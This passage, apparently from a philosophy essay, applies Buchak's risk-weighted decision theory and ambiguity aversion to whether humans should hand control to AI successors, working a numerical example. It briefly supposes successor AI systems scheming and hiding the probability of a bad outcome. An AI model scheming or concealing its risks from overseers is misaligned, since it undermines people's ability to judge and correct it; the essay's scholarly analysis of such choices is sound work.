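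Buchak, in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, shows that risk avoidance and ambiguity aversion can each give donors a good reason to divide their money among several charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one. Each might also be a reason to divide the universe as Bentham's Bulldog suggests, if the successors would keep to the division.

Ambiguity aversion may also be more reasonable about AI than about many other things. Peres cites experiments by Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve, who found that people minded unknown odds less once they were sure nobody could interfere with the draw. This suggests that some people dislike unknown odds because they suspect a trick. That suspicion is fair when successors might be scheming, since p3 could be hard to estimate partly because they were hiding it.

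### Where the probabilities come from

Buchak's earlier paper *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* uses her theory to argue for a position between Harsanyi's and Rawls's, on which everyone's interests matter, but those of the relatively worse off matter more. Her parties, like Rawls's, choose behind a veil of ignorance. They assume an equal chance of being each person in society and maximize risk-weighted expected utility, using the most cautious attitude toward risk that is still reasonable.

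Weithman rejects the assumption of equal chances, which Buchak takes from Harsanyi. To work out their prospects under a principle of justice, the parties would have to know how many people that principle would put in each social class. Weithman doubts that anyone could know this for some of the principles they have to compare. Buchak replies that we can suppose, at least for the sake of argument, that the information exists, and that knowing it would not make the parties less impartial.

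Weithman answers that impartiality isn't enough. The parties are choosing the most basic principles for a whole society, so he thinks their situation has to reflect more demanding moral ideals, which rule out using such information. He accepts that Buchak's theory may suit other questions about distribution.

His moral argument doesn't apply to AI successors, because real people have no reason to ignore evidence about them. But the difficulty about information is worse for AI succession, which has no list of equally likely positions to start from. Buchak's function doesn't remove this difficulty, because it only changes the weight of probabilities that somebody has already supplied.

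Suppose the evidence shows only that p3 is between 1 and 40 per cent. For a risk-avoidant person who squares probabilities, handing over is worth between about 96 and −28, depending on p3, so risk-avoidance alone doesn't settle the choice. An ambiguity-averse person who doesn't square probabilities assumes the worst figure, 40 per cent, values handing over at 20, and accepts. Someone with both attitudes values it at −28 and keeps control.
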